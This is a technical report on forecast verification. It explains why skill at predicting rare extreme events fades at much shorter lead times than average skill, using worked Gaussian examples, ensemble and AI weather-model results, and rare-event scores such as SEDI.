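# How far ahead extreme and rare harmful events can be predicted, compared with average conditions

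## Forecast skill, lead time and rare harmful events

Forecasters judge a prediction model by comparing its forecasts with what later happened, which meteorologists call verification. They often report how many days ahead the model beats a simple guess. That number usually comes from an average over all cases, most of which are ordinary days, but people who have to guard against floods, heatwaves or blackouts care about a handful of days in a decade. If a model is good on average ten days ahead, can they rely on the probability it gives for a one-in-a-hundred event ten days ahead?

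Average forecast skill does not show how far ahead rare events can be predicted, which needs a separate check. In a simple example worked out below, the best possible forecast stays at least a tenth better than a simple guess for nearly 17 days when averaged over all outcomes, but for less than 8 days on the one-in-a-hundred event.

### Events, lead times and reference forecasts

An event is usually a quantity crossing a threshold, such as daily rainfall above 50 mm at one station. Its base rate, p, is its long-run frequency. Events called "extreme" can be fairly common. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) counts an observation as extreme when it exceeds the 95th percentile of the station's own record (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*), which gives a base rate of about one in twenty. Many of the harms that worry safety engineers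 are far rarer.

Lead time, τ, is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment the forecast is about. (Usage varies between fields. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, use "lead time" for the target date and "forecast horizon" for the span leading up to it.)

A single model run is unreliable at long lead times, so forecasting centres run an ensemble of many runs from slightly different starting states. The spread of the runs represents the uncertainty. If five runs in fifty cross the threshold for an extreme event, the forecast probability is about 10%. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) explain in *The Forecast Skill Horizon* that the squared error of a single run eventually grows to twice the natural variance of the weather, which is worse than forecasting the long-run mean. An ensemble can still carry some information near this limit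 of predictability. The ensemble they studied had 51 members, so the smallest non-zero frequency it could produce was about 2%, double the base rate of a one-in-a-hundred event.

Whether a forecast is good depends on what else one could have used. The reference forecast is the simple forecast that a model must beat. Usually it is climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes for the place and season; sometimes it is persistence, the assumption that present conditions will continue. Skill is the improvement over the reference:

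$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score of the forecast}}{\text{average score of the reference}}$$

for scores where lower is better and a perfect forecast gets 0. Skill is then 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the reference, and negative for one that is worse.

A fair climatology uses past weather from around the same time of year as the forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher built theirs from 100 stretches of past weather, using five start dates around the forecast's calendar date in each of 20 years. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), which presents a machine-learning weather model called GEM-2, draws 200 stretches from the preceding 50 years, within three days of the calendar date, and favours recent years. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a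 study of tropical Africa, repeats an older warning that pooling data from different climates produces apparent skill that is not real. For example, a model can beat a reference that mixes summer with winter just by reproducing the seasons.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

For a yes-or-no event, the standard score for a probability forecast is the Brier score,

$$BS = (f - o)^2,$$

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Rare events make this number look flattering. A forecaster who always gives 0% for a one-in-a-hundred event gets an average of 0.0100, and one who always gives 1% gets 0.0099. Both are close to the perfect 0, and neither forecaster has told anyone anything about which days are dangerous. Dividing by the reference's score removes the flattery.

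The Brier score is proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she actually believes. The algebra is short. If the true probability is q and she states f, her expected score is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when f = q. A test can easily lose propriety by accident. For example, if disaster forecasts are scored only on days when a disaster struck, a forecast of 100% always scores best. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem, which is usually called the forecaster's dilemma.

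Often the forecast is a whole distribution and not one probability. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y for the outcome itself. The continuous ranked probability score is

$$CRPS = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz,$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "the outcome exceeds z". The CRPS is therefore the Brier score summed over all thresholds, and it is proper too. For a forecast that names a single value it reduces to the absolute error.

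A model can also have a good CRPS but forecast extremes poorly, because the score sums over all thresholds. For a quantity with a normal (bell-curve) distribution, the thresholds above the one-in-a-hundred level contribute only about 0.6% of climatology's average CRPS (the author's own arithmetic). A model could do badly at those thresholds with little effect on its total score, so statisticians also use a threshold-weighted version, the twCRPS. Proper scores share the same ideal forecast, but Allen (2023) points out in *Weighted scoringRules* that an unweighted score and a weighted one may rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

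### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast can fail separately on calibration and on discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so an event should happen on about 10% of the days when its forecast probability is 10%. They discriminate well if the forecasts issued before an event differ from those issued when no event follows.

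The Brier score contains both. Group the days by their forecast probability f, and let q now be the frequency of the event within each group. The average score over all days is then

$$\overline{BS} = \underbrace{\overline{(f-q)^2}}_{\text{calibration error}} + \; p(1-p) \; - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{discrimination}}.$$

The middle term depends only on the base rate. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day has no calibration error, because f = q = p, and no discrimination, because there is only one group. Her skill against climatology is zero because her forecasts are the same as climatology's. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a paper on solar radiation forecasts, likewise describes climatology as perfectly reliable by definition and, because it is constant, without resolution (the verification literature's word for the last term).

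Suppose an event happens on one day in a hundred, and a forecaster gives it a 90% chance before every occurrence and an 80% chance on every other day. She discriminates perfectly, but her Brier skill is about −63. Anyone with enough past cases could correct her forecasts by relabelling 90% as "certain" and 80% as "no chance". Relabelling can't improve the constant forecast in this way, because it is the same on every day. Rare events make such corrections difficult because there are few past cases to learn from.

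ECMWF routinely monitors its ensemble rainfall forecasts with two measures. The CRPS skill is more sensitive to calibration, while the "diagonal skill score" puts more weight on discrimination. In their 2025 review, Haiden and colleagues report a positive signal in the diagonal skill score and none in the CRPS skill.

### One forecast, several horizons

The prediction horizon is the longest lead time at which skill stays above a stated cut-off. For weather, Buizza and Leutbecher define it as the lead time at which an ensemble's average CRPS stops being significantly lower than climatology's, at the 99% level. Because this definition uses a significance test, their horizon also depends on the number of cases, here 107 forecasts over a year. Computing such a limit requires a choice of event, as well as the three things Wesselkamp and colleagues list in their work on ecology: something to verify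 against, a scoring function and a tolerance for error.

A small example shows how much these choices matter. It uses a daily quantity whose long-run distribution is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its values on different days are jointly normal, and the correlation between values τ days apart is ρ = e^(−τ/20), which is 0.95 after one day and 0.61 after ten. A forecaster who knows these facts and today's value x can issue the exact distribution for τ days ahead, which is normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². Nobody with the same information could do better, so the limits on skill come from the quantity's randomness and not from errors in the model. The one-in-a-hundred event is a value above 2.33. The horizons in the table are in days and were calculated for this report, not taken from published results.

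| What the score covers | Reference | Cut-off 0.10 | Cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution (CRPS) | Climatology | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Value above the median, p = 0.5 (Brier) | Climatology | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Value above 2.33, p = 0.01 (Brier) | Climatology | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| Forecast mean (squared error) | Climatology | 23.0 | 30.0 |
| Forecast mean (squared error) | Persistence | No end | No end |

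At the ten-day lead time in the opening question, the forecast has a CRPS skill of 0.20 and a Brier skill of 0.07 for the rare event. A user who required a skill of at least 0.10 would accept the forecast for its average performance but reject it for predicting the rare event.

The ten-day forecast of the rare event still has some value. The forecast probability of exceeding 2.33 in ten days is 12% if today's value is 2.33 and 0.17% if it is zero, a seventyfold difference, and the probabilities are exactly calibrated. Whether a Brier skill of 0.07 is too low depends on how the forecast would be used and on whether Brier skill is a suitable measure for rare events. Doubts about its suitability have led to scores designed for them, such as the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI).

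The persistence row is correct, even though skill rises with lead time. Skill against persistence in this example is (1 − ρ)/2, which starts near zero and climbs towards one half because the assumption that tomorrow will be like today loses accuracy faster than the forecast does. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) finds a similar pattern when it tests a cloud-cover model on the fifth of cases with the largest changes, against a reference that carries the observed clouds along with their motion. The model's relative skill rises over the 12-hour window because the reference becomes less accurate. Persistence can still be the right reference if it is what people would otherwise use. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), on particulate air pollution, defines its horizon as the longest lead time with positive skill over persistence, and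 describes this as an operational criterion, not a theoretical limit.

Published horizons also vary with the type of forecast, the score and the baseline. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over the northern hemisphere, a standard measure of large-scale weather, Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of 17 days for a single forecast judged by root-mean-square error and 22 days for the ensemble judged by CRPS (21 in one of their tables). Over the southern hemisphere, the single forecast had the longer horizon, at 21.5 days compared with 19 for the ensemble. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether the tropical Pacific will be in its El Niño, La Niña or neutral phase. The system beats climatology at lead times of up to 22 months on a ranked probability score, a relative of the CRPS for ordered categories, and up to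 24 months on a measure of discrimination. It beats random guessing at every lead time considered. El Niño was easier to predict than the other two phases throughout.

Cut-offs for forecast skill call for particular caution because people choose them for different reasons. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, base theirs on what a user needs. If farmers need forecasts that are 80% accurate and accuracy stays at that level for only ten days, monthly forecasts are of no value to them. ECMWF often uses cut-offs to track its own progress. It reports the lead time at which CRPS skill for rainfall drops below 10%, a figure it chose, according to Haiden and colleagues, so that the score would measure skill at about seven days. For temperature some 1.5 km up, its *Lead time of continuous ranked probability skill score (CRPSS)* chart uses 25%. ECMWF's cut-offs are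 sensible for comparing one year with the next, but they were never meant to mark the point where a forecast stops being safe to act on.

The forecast horizon can also depend on what is averaged. In *Forecast error growth*, Chu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the time at which the average error crosses a threshold from the average of the times at which individual forecasts cross it. In their model, the individual times also have a long upper tail, so a few forecasts stay accurate for unusually long. A single horizon does not show how early the worst forecasts fail.

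### An event on a day and an event within a period

The forecasts discussed so far are for a particular day, such as whether a value will exceed a threshold on day ten. People who want to prevent harm more often ask whether it will exceed the threshold at any time in the next ten days. ECMWF publishes a forecast of this kind for tropical cyclones, which gives the probability that a cyclone will pass within 120 km of a given place during the next ten days.

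The probability of an event on each day does not determine the probability of at least one event over a longer period. Suppose the chance of the event is 1% on each of ten days. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one event is 9.6%. If the event always happens on all ten days or none, the chance is 1%, and if it never happens on more than one day, the chance is 10%. Correct daily forecasts are consistent with all three cases, so the forecaster also needs to know how the days depend on each other. A forecast for a period also covers a range of lead times. A model with good skill on day two and none on day ten can still show some skill for "within ten days", all of it from the earlier days.

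Guaranteed-safe AI is a research programme that seeks quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. Its proponents want to use a world model, meaning a model of the AI system's environment, to show that the probability of a specified harm within a period T is at most some small number ε. This bound is only as trustworthy as the world model's probabilities for rare outcomes over the whole period, and good average skill does not show that those probabilities are reliable.

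## Why one forecasting system has several horizons

In the Gaussian example above, a single forecast had horizons between 11.6 and 30 days against climatology, all at a cut-off of 0.05. The formulas behind those figures show how much of the difference comes from the scores and how much from the forecast itself.

### The example in full

Let Y be the outcome and X the signal, meaning what the forecaster knows when she issues the forecast (earlier, this was today's value). The set-up is the same as before except for the correlation, which is now

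$$\rho = e^{-\tau/5},$$

where the lead time τ is in days. The earlier version divided τ by 20. Every skill below depends on τ only through ρ, so a quantity that loses its memory four times faster has horizons exactly four times shorter, and nothing else changes. The event is still an outcome above 2.326, with a base rate of 1%. All numbers for the example are the author's own arithmetic.

Given X, the outcome is again normal with mean ρX and variance 1 − ρ², so the ideal probability for the event is

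$$q(X) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho X - 2.326}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At very short lead times q is nearly always close to 0 or 1. At long ones it is close to 1% whatever the signal.

### Three skills from one signal

The single-valued forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, ρX. Its average squared error is 1 − ρ², compared with 1 for climatology, so its skill is ρ², also called the share of variance explained.

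For the CRPS, it helps to use a second form of the score, which Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) give in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*: the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. If the forecast is ideal, the outcome behaves like another draw, and the expected score is half the average distance between two draws. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ this comes to σ/√π. Climatology has σ = 1 and the forecast has σ = √(1 − ρ²), which gives

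$$\text{CRPS skill} = 1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

*Improving the Predictability of the Madden-Julian Oscillation at Subseasonal Scales* (2025) gives a closed formula for a normal forecast's CRPS, and averaging that formula produces the same result.

The Brier skill for the event takes one more step. An ideal forecast has no calibration error, so the decomposition given earlier leaves only the discrimination term, and the skill is Var(q)/p(1 − p). To find the variance, imagine two futures that share today's signal but have independent noise. Given the signal, each crosses the threshold with probability q, so both cross with probability q². The average of q² is thus the probability that two standard normal variables both exceed 2.326 when their correlation is ρ². Meyer (2009) derives the same variance in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* for the Vasicek distribution, which comes from the modelling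 of credit risk. Writing u for the threshold and φ for the normal density, a classical series then gives

$$\text{Brier skill} = \frac{\varphi(u)^2}{p(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} He_{k-1}(u)^2\, \frac{\rho^{2k}}{k!}.$$

The He are Hermite polynomials: He₀ = 1, He₁ = u, He₂ = u² − 1, and so on. For the one-in-a-hundred event the series begins

$$0.072\rho^2 + 0.194\rho^4 + 0.233\rho^6 + 0.094\rho^8 + \dots$$

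*The Bivariate Normal Integral via Owen's T Function* (2023) notes that a series of this kind converges a little faster than a geometric one, so a few terms are enough unless the lead time is very short. The first term alone is a good approximation only when ρ is small. At a cut-off of 0.05, it gives a horizon of less than one day, compared with nearly three days from the full series.

| Lead time (days) | Correlation ρ | Variance explained | CRPS skill | Brier skill, 1% event |
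|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the horizons are 7.5 days for variance explained, 5.8 days for the CRPS and 2.9 days for the rare event. The gap between 7.5 and 5.8 days comes from how the two scores measure skill, not from extremes. CRPS skill measures the fractional reduction in the forecast's standard deviation, while squared-error skill measures the fractional reduction in its variance, which is larger.

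### Why skill on the rare event goes first

A forecaster needs a very strong signal to raise a 1% probability by much. At the 2.9-day horizon, the event's probability is 0.25% if the signal is 0, 1.6% if it is 1, 7% if it is 2 and 22% if it is 3. The event is more likely than not only if the signal exceeds 4.1, which happens on about one day in 60,000. Nearly all the events therefore happen on days when their forecast probability was low, even though the forecast was as good as it could be.

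For a calibrated forecast, the Brier skill equals the average forecast probability before events minus the average before non-events. At 2.9 days, those averages are about 6% and 1%, and their difference is the cut-off of 0.05. Perfect skill would require a forecast of 100% before every event and 0% before every non-event.

Rarer events have shorter horizons on this scale. At the same cut-off of 0.05, the horizon is 6.4 days for an outcome above the median, 4.3 days for a one-in-twenty event, 2.9 days for one in a hundred and 1.8 days for one in a thousand.

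The dynamics of the example are the same for extremes as for ordinary conditions, and the outcome varies around its forecast mean by the same amount in both cases. At long lead times, all three skills also shrink at the same rate, halving every 1.7 days, and the ratio of Brier skill to variance explained settles at about 7%. Tail skill is lost early partly because it is measured on the Brier scale. When warnings are issued as often as the event occurs, SEDI approaches ρ as the event becomes rarer, so the horizon measured by SEDI does not shrink to zero.

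Real systems can depart from this pattern, and in some the dynamics make large events harder or easier to predict than small ones. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the output of three AI weather models and one physics-based model, then scored it with the twCRPS at progressively higher thresholds. Skill fell as the threshold rose for temperature, as in the Gaussian example, but at very high thresholds it generally improved slightly for pressure, wind speed and rainfall. The example is therefore a poor guide to how much tail skill a particular weather variable will have, but it does show that a short tail horizon needs no special cause.

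### An ideal forecast never reaches zero skill

All three formulas give a positive skill at every lead time. The ideal forecast is calibrated, and it always discriminates a little because ρ never quite reaches zero. It has a horizon only because somebody has chosen a cut-off, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Cut-off | Variance explained (days) | CRPS (days) | Brier, 1% event (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
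| 0.10 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 10.8 |

Even the ratio between the horizons depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.10, the horizon for variance explained is nearly three times as long as the horizon for the rare event, but at 0.001 it is only 1.6 times as long. A statement such as "the tail horizon is a third of the mean horizon" therefore means little without the cut-off.

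Published skill can stay above zero for a similar reason. Gneiting and colleagues convert each single-valued weather forecast into a distribution by fitting it to the same outcomes they use to score it. This guarantees a skill between 0 and 1 against a climatology that pools the whole year. The guarantee does not cover a reference that uses additional information, such as a climatology that varies with the seasons. Against that reference, the models' advantage disappeared at about ten days for temperature and wind speed, but they were still ahead at ten days for pressure.

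A badly scaled forecast can reach zero even against the weaker reference. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) set out the algebra in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. If a single-valued forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with an outcome of variance 1, its average squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho.$$

If the forecaster issues X itself, without shrinking it towards the mean, then σ = 1, the error is 2 − 2ρ and the skill is 2ρ − 1. The skill reaches zero after 3.5 days, when ρ = 0.5, and keeps falling towards −1. The forecast ρX contains exactly the same information, but its skill never reaches zero. At the 0.05 cut-off, multiplying X by ρ lengthens the horizon from 3.2 days to 7.5.

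### Why training on squared error smooths forecasts

The same expression explains why the forecasts of many AI weather models vary less than the weather does, which is a well-known weakness. The expression is smallest at σ = ρ, so training on squared error produces forecasts that vary less and less as ρ falls with lead time. At long enough lead times, such a model predicts the average every day.

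A forecast can lower its average squared error by spreading a storm across the places it might hit. Suppose a storm of strength 1 is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecast that names one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so 1 on average. The wrong forecast is penalized once for missing the storm in one town and once for predicting it in the other, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of strength ½ in both towns always has a total squared error of ½, but it predicts half-strength storms in both towns when there will be a full-strength storm in only one.

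Subich and colleagues tracked this smoothing during the training of GraphCast, an AI model that produces a single forecast for the globe. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, they compared the size of the predicted variations with how well those variations correlated with the real ones. After a rapid early adjustment, the two measures stayed close together through training, as the algebra implies. When training extended to forecasts three days ahead, smoothing increased at the longer lead times. For example, GraphCast's forecast of winter storm Eunice in February 2022, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth.

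Other models behave in the same way. *FastNet* (2025) reports that training on squared error blurs the finer features of its forecasts, more so at longer lead times. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) found that rollout training, in which a model learns from the errors of several successive steps of its own forecast, significantly reduced how much forecasts varied around climatology for every variable. This made the later part of the forecast less realistic.

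In the Gaussian example, users who read the mean forecast literally would miss most extremes. The outcome exceeds 2.326 on 1% of days, but the mean forecast ρX exceeds it on only 0.22% of days at a one-day lead, 0.026% at two days and about once in 240 years at three days. A warning system that waited for the mean forecast to cross the threshold would almost never issue a three-day warning.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) made a comparable count for real models in *Beyond the record*. They counted how often each model's forecasts for land areas in 2020 exceeded the local wind record for the calendar month, using records from 1979 to 2019. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the records, contained 2,676 such cases. HRES is ECMWF's physics-based forecast, and the other three are AI models that issue a single value.

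| Forecast wind records | 2 days ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 4,438 | 4,533 | 4,681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1,344 | 1,369 | 1,452 |
| GraphCast | 1,210 | 810 | 681 |
| FuXi | 1,096 | 795 | 38 |

FuXi had almost stopped predicting wind records by day ten, but Pangu-Weather had not. The difference may come from the lead times for which developers tuned each model. FuXi uses separate versions tuned for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15, GraphCast's training reached three days ahead, and Pangu-Weather chains together steps of a day or less. That order matches the table, although the models differ in many other ways and GraphCast's count of cold records rose with lead time. The counts also don't show which predicted records were correct. HRES predicted far more wind records than ERA5 contained, so some of those predictions must be false alarms if ERA5 is right.

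Forecasts that understate extremes can still contain useful information about them. Multiplying X by ρ loses no information, so a forecaster who knows ρ can recover the ideal probability q(X) from the smoothed value. Biegert and colleagues describe a forecaster who sees a predicted temperature below the warning threshold but remembers that extreme heat has often followed similar predictions. If she has enough past cases, she can still warn of a substantial risk.

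For the same reason, a large error on extreme days does not prove that a model is faulty. In the Gaussian example, the outcome averages 2.67 on days when the event happens, but the best possible mean forecast for those days averages only 0.80 at a three-day lead and 0.36 at five days. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that if an evaluator keeps only outcomes above a threshold, even an ideal mean forecast will be too low on average, and for a given forecast the shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises. This is a form of the forecaster's dilemma, so underprediction of record events does not by itself show that a model can't predict beyond its training data.

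Developers can also change the loss that a model is trained to minimize. Subich and colleagues split the squared error into a part for variations of the wrong size and a part for poor correlation, then altered the second part so that a model could no longer reduce it by smoothing its forecasts. In the one-variable example, their adjusted loss is smallest at σ = 1. After they retrained GraphCast this way, its forecasts were realistic down to scales of 160 km, compared with 1,250 km before, and it predicted tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds better. Its squared error is larger, however, because a full-strength forecast of an uncertain storm will often put it in the wrong place. A single sharp forecast also doesn't give the user a probability.

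### How an ensemble keeps the extremes

An ensemble can represent uncertainty without making each forecast less extreme. In the Gaussian example, every member of an ideal ensemble is a random draw from the distribution with mean ρX and variance 1 − ρ². Across all days, the means contribute a variance of ρ² and the draws contribute 1 − ρ², so the total is 1 at every lead time. Members therefore exceed 2.326 on 1% of occasions, exactly as often as the real outcome does. The ensemble average is still the smooth forecast ρX.

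A single member's squared-error skill is 2ρ² − 1, which reaches zero after 1.7 days because the member contains random noise as well as the signal. Training such a member on squared error would remove the noise and bring back the smoothing. Scoring the whole ensemble with the CRPS avoids this, because the CRPS rewards members for spreading out as widely as the outcomes do. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) describes a global model trained this way and reports that one member of a forecast, checked by eye, showed no blurring at 15 or even 60 days. This single case concerns realism, not skill, so readers should not expect a realistic storm on day 60 to match a real one.

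Running many forecasts does not guarantee that any of them will be sharp. Subich and colleagues point to a large ensemble built from 29 separately trained networks. It was well calibrated overall, even though each member forecast was too smooth.

The size of the ensemble also affects the tail horizon. With M members, the share above the threshold varies randomly around q, which raises the expected Brier score by a factor of 1 + 1/M. This increase is small, but it can cancel the skill for rare events, which is also small. In the Gaussian example, a perfect 50-member ensemble has no Brier skill for the 1% event after 4.4 days, whereas its average has squared-error skill for 9.8 days. Van Velthoven and colleagues use "fair" versions of the scores, which remove this penalty, to compare ensembles of different sizes. The penalty still applies when a user takes the raw share of 50 members as the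 probability of harm.

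## Scoring yes-or-no warnings with the symmetric extremal dependence index

Many people never see a forecast probability. They see only whether a warning was issued, and they judge the forecaster by what happened next. Most scores for such warnings become uninformative when events are rare. Statisticians have designed scores that remain useful for rare events, but these give much longer prediction horizons than the Brier score does.

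### The two-by-two table

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps predicted where tornadoes would and would not occur in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, give his results as a two-by-two table:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
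| Tornado predicted | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| No tornado predicted | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections |

The hit rate H is the share of events that had a warning, here 28/51 or 55%. The false alarm rate F is the share of non-events that had one, here 72/2,752 or 2.6%. F can be tiny even when most warnings are wrong, as when 72 of Finley's 100 tornado predictions failed.

Finley was right 96.6% of the time, which he regarded as a great success. Critics soon noticed that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado. In the same year, G. K. Gilbert proposed a score that ignores the correct rejections:

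$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

Finley's threat score is 0.23. Meteorologists still use this score widely, often under the name critical success index (CSI).

### Why ordinary scores vanish for rare events

The Gaussian example shows how the threat score changes as events become rarer. Suppose the forecaster warns whenever her signal X is in its top 1%, so that she warns as often as the one-in-a-hundred event occurs. Let the correlation ρ between signal and outcome be 0.5, as it is about three and a half days ahead. In 100,000 days there will be about 1,000 events and 1,000 warnings, with 129 hits, 871 misses and 871 false alarms. Random warnings would get ten hits, so she gets about thirteen times as many as chance, but her threat score is only 0.07.

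In the next table, ρ stays at 0.5 while the event becomes rarer, and warnings are always as frequent as events. The odds ratio is the odds of a warning before an event divided by the odds of a warning before a non-event. The last two columns show the indices explained below. The author calculated all figures for the Gaussian example.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Threat score | Odds ratio | EDI | SEDI |
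|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.19 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.07 | 17 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.03 | 61 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.01 | 244 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The forecaster has the same information in every row, but the threat score alone makes her look much worse at predicting rarer events, and the odds ratio alone makes her look much better.

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) show in *The extreme dependency score* that this happens to nearly every standard score. They assume that the hit rate falls as a power of the base rate,

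$$H \approx \kappa p^{\delta},$$

where κ and δ are constants that depend on the forecasting system, and that the ratio of warnings to events settles at some fixed value. If δ is above zero, the threat score and its relatives all tend to zero, however good the system is. The share of correct forecasts tends to 1, even for random warnings. A hit rate that stays above zero for ever rarer events is possible in theory, but Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system that had achieved it.

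### From the extreme dependency score to SEDI

Their remedy was the extreme dependency score,

$$EDS = \frac{\ln p - \ln H}{\ln p + \ln H}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the power δ into a ratio that does not vanish when p and H both shrink. However, the formula does not count false alarms. A forecaster who warns every day has H = 1 and therefore a perfect EDS of 1.

The EDS also depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give the example of a system with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. If the event happens 10% of the time, the EDS is 0.59. If the system stays the same but the event happens 30% of the time in the next sample, the EDS drops to 0.34. A weather service that tracked its EDS from year to year could therefore mistake a stormier year for a decline in forecast skill.

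In 2009, meteorologists who were checking cloud forecasts introduced a symmetric version, SEDS, which replaces the first p in the formula with the share of occasions that had a warning. False alarms now lower the score, and always warning no longer gives a perfect one. The base rate still matters, but less. Ferro and Stephenson removed it altogether by using F in place of p, which gave them the extremal dependence index,

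$$EDI = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H},$$

and its symmetric form,

$$SEDI = \frac{\ln[F(1-H)] - \ln[H(1-F)]}{\ln[F(1-H)] + \ln[H(1-F)]}.$$

For their example system, the four scores come out as follows:

| Score | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| SEDS | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| EDI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SEDI | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both indices range from −1 to 1, with 0 for random warnings. They rise with the hit rate and fall with the false alarm rate. "Symmetric" means that SEDI, unlike EDI, stays the same if one swaps the labels of events and non-events. The numerator of SEDI is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, so SEDI can be read as an odds ratio rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

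The two indices treat empty cells in the table differently. EDI is 1 for any system with no misses, even if it issued some false alarms. SEDI is undefined when any of the four cells is zero, which is a practical problem for very rare events. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.5, ten years of daily forecasts would contain on average 3.7 one-in-a-thousand events and only 0.2 hits, so the hits cell would usually be zero.

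An index is independent of the base rate if it depends only on H and F, just as the sensitivity of a medical test does not depend on how many people have the disease. The index can still change when the threshold rises, because a higher threshold defines a new event, which the system may predict better or worse.

### What the indices measure

Suppose again that H falls as κp^δ, and that F is close to p because warnings are about as frequent as events and mostly false. Then

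$$EDI \approx \frac{(1-\delta)\ln p - \ln\kappa}{(1+\delta)\ln p + \ln\kappa} \;\to\; \frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

SEDI has the same limit because ln(1 − F) and ln(1 − H) both go to zero. For very rare events, the indices therefore measure how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer. When an event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls by a factor of 10^δ. Random warnings have δ = 1 and an index of 0, while a system whose hit rate did not fall would have δ = 0 and an index of 1.

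Stephenson and colleagues applied the EDS, which has the same limit, to 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall totals at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The EDS levelled off at about 0.65 for the Met Office model and 0.35 for a persistence forecast, which correspond to δ = 0.21 and δ = 0.48. Each tenfold increase in rarity would then divide the hit rate by about 1.6 for the Met Office model and by 3 for the persistence forecast.

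For the Gaussian example, the limit is the correlation ρ itself. If X and Y both exceed a high threshold u, so does their average, which has variance (1 + ρ)/2. The probability of this shrinks roughly like exp(−u²/(1 + ρ)), while the base rate shrinks roughly like exp(−u²/2). The joint probability therefore behaves like p^(2/(1+ρ)), and dividing by p gives a hit rate with

$$\delta = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta} = \rho.$$

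SEDI approaches this limit very slowly as events become rarer. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.41 for the one-in-a-hundred event and only about 0.44 for a one-in-a-million event. The SEDI of a moderately rare event may therefore be a poor estimate of the limit.

The limit also leaves out κ, which can matter more than δ in practice. Suppose system A has κ = 1 and δ = 0.5, while system B has κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. B has the higher limiting index (0.43 versus 0.33), but A catches 10% of one-in-a-hundred events and B catches only 8%. B catches more than A only when events are rarer than about one in a thousand. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that κ may be important.

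### A respectable index with most events missed

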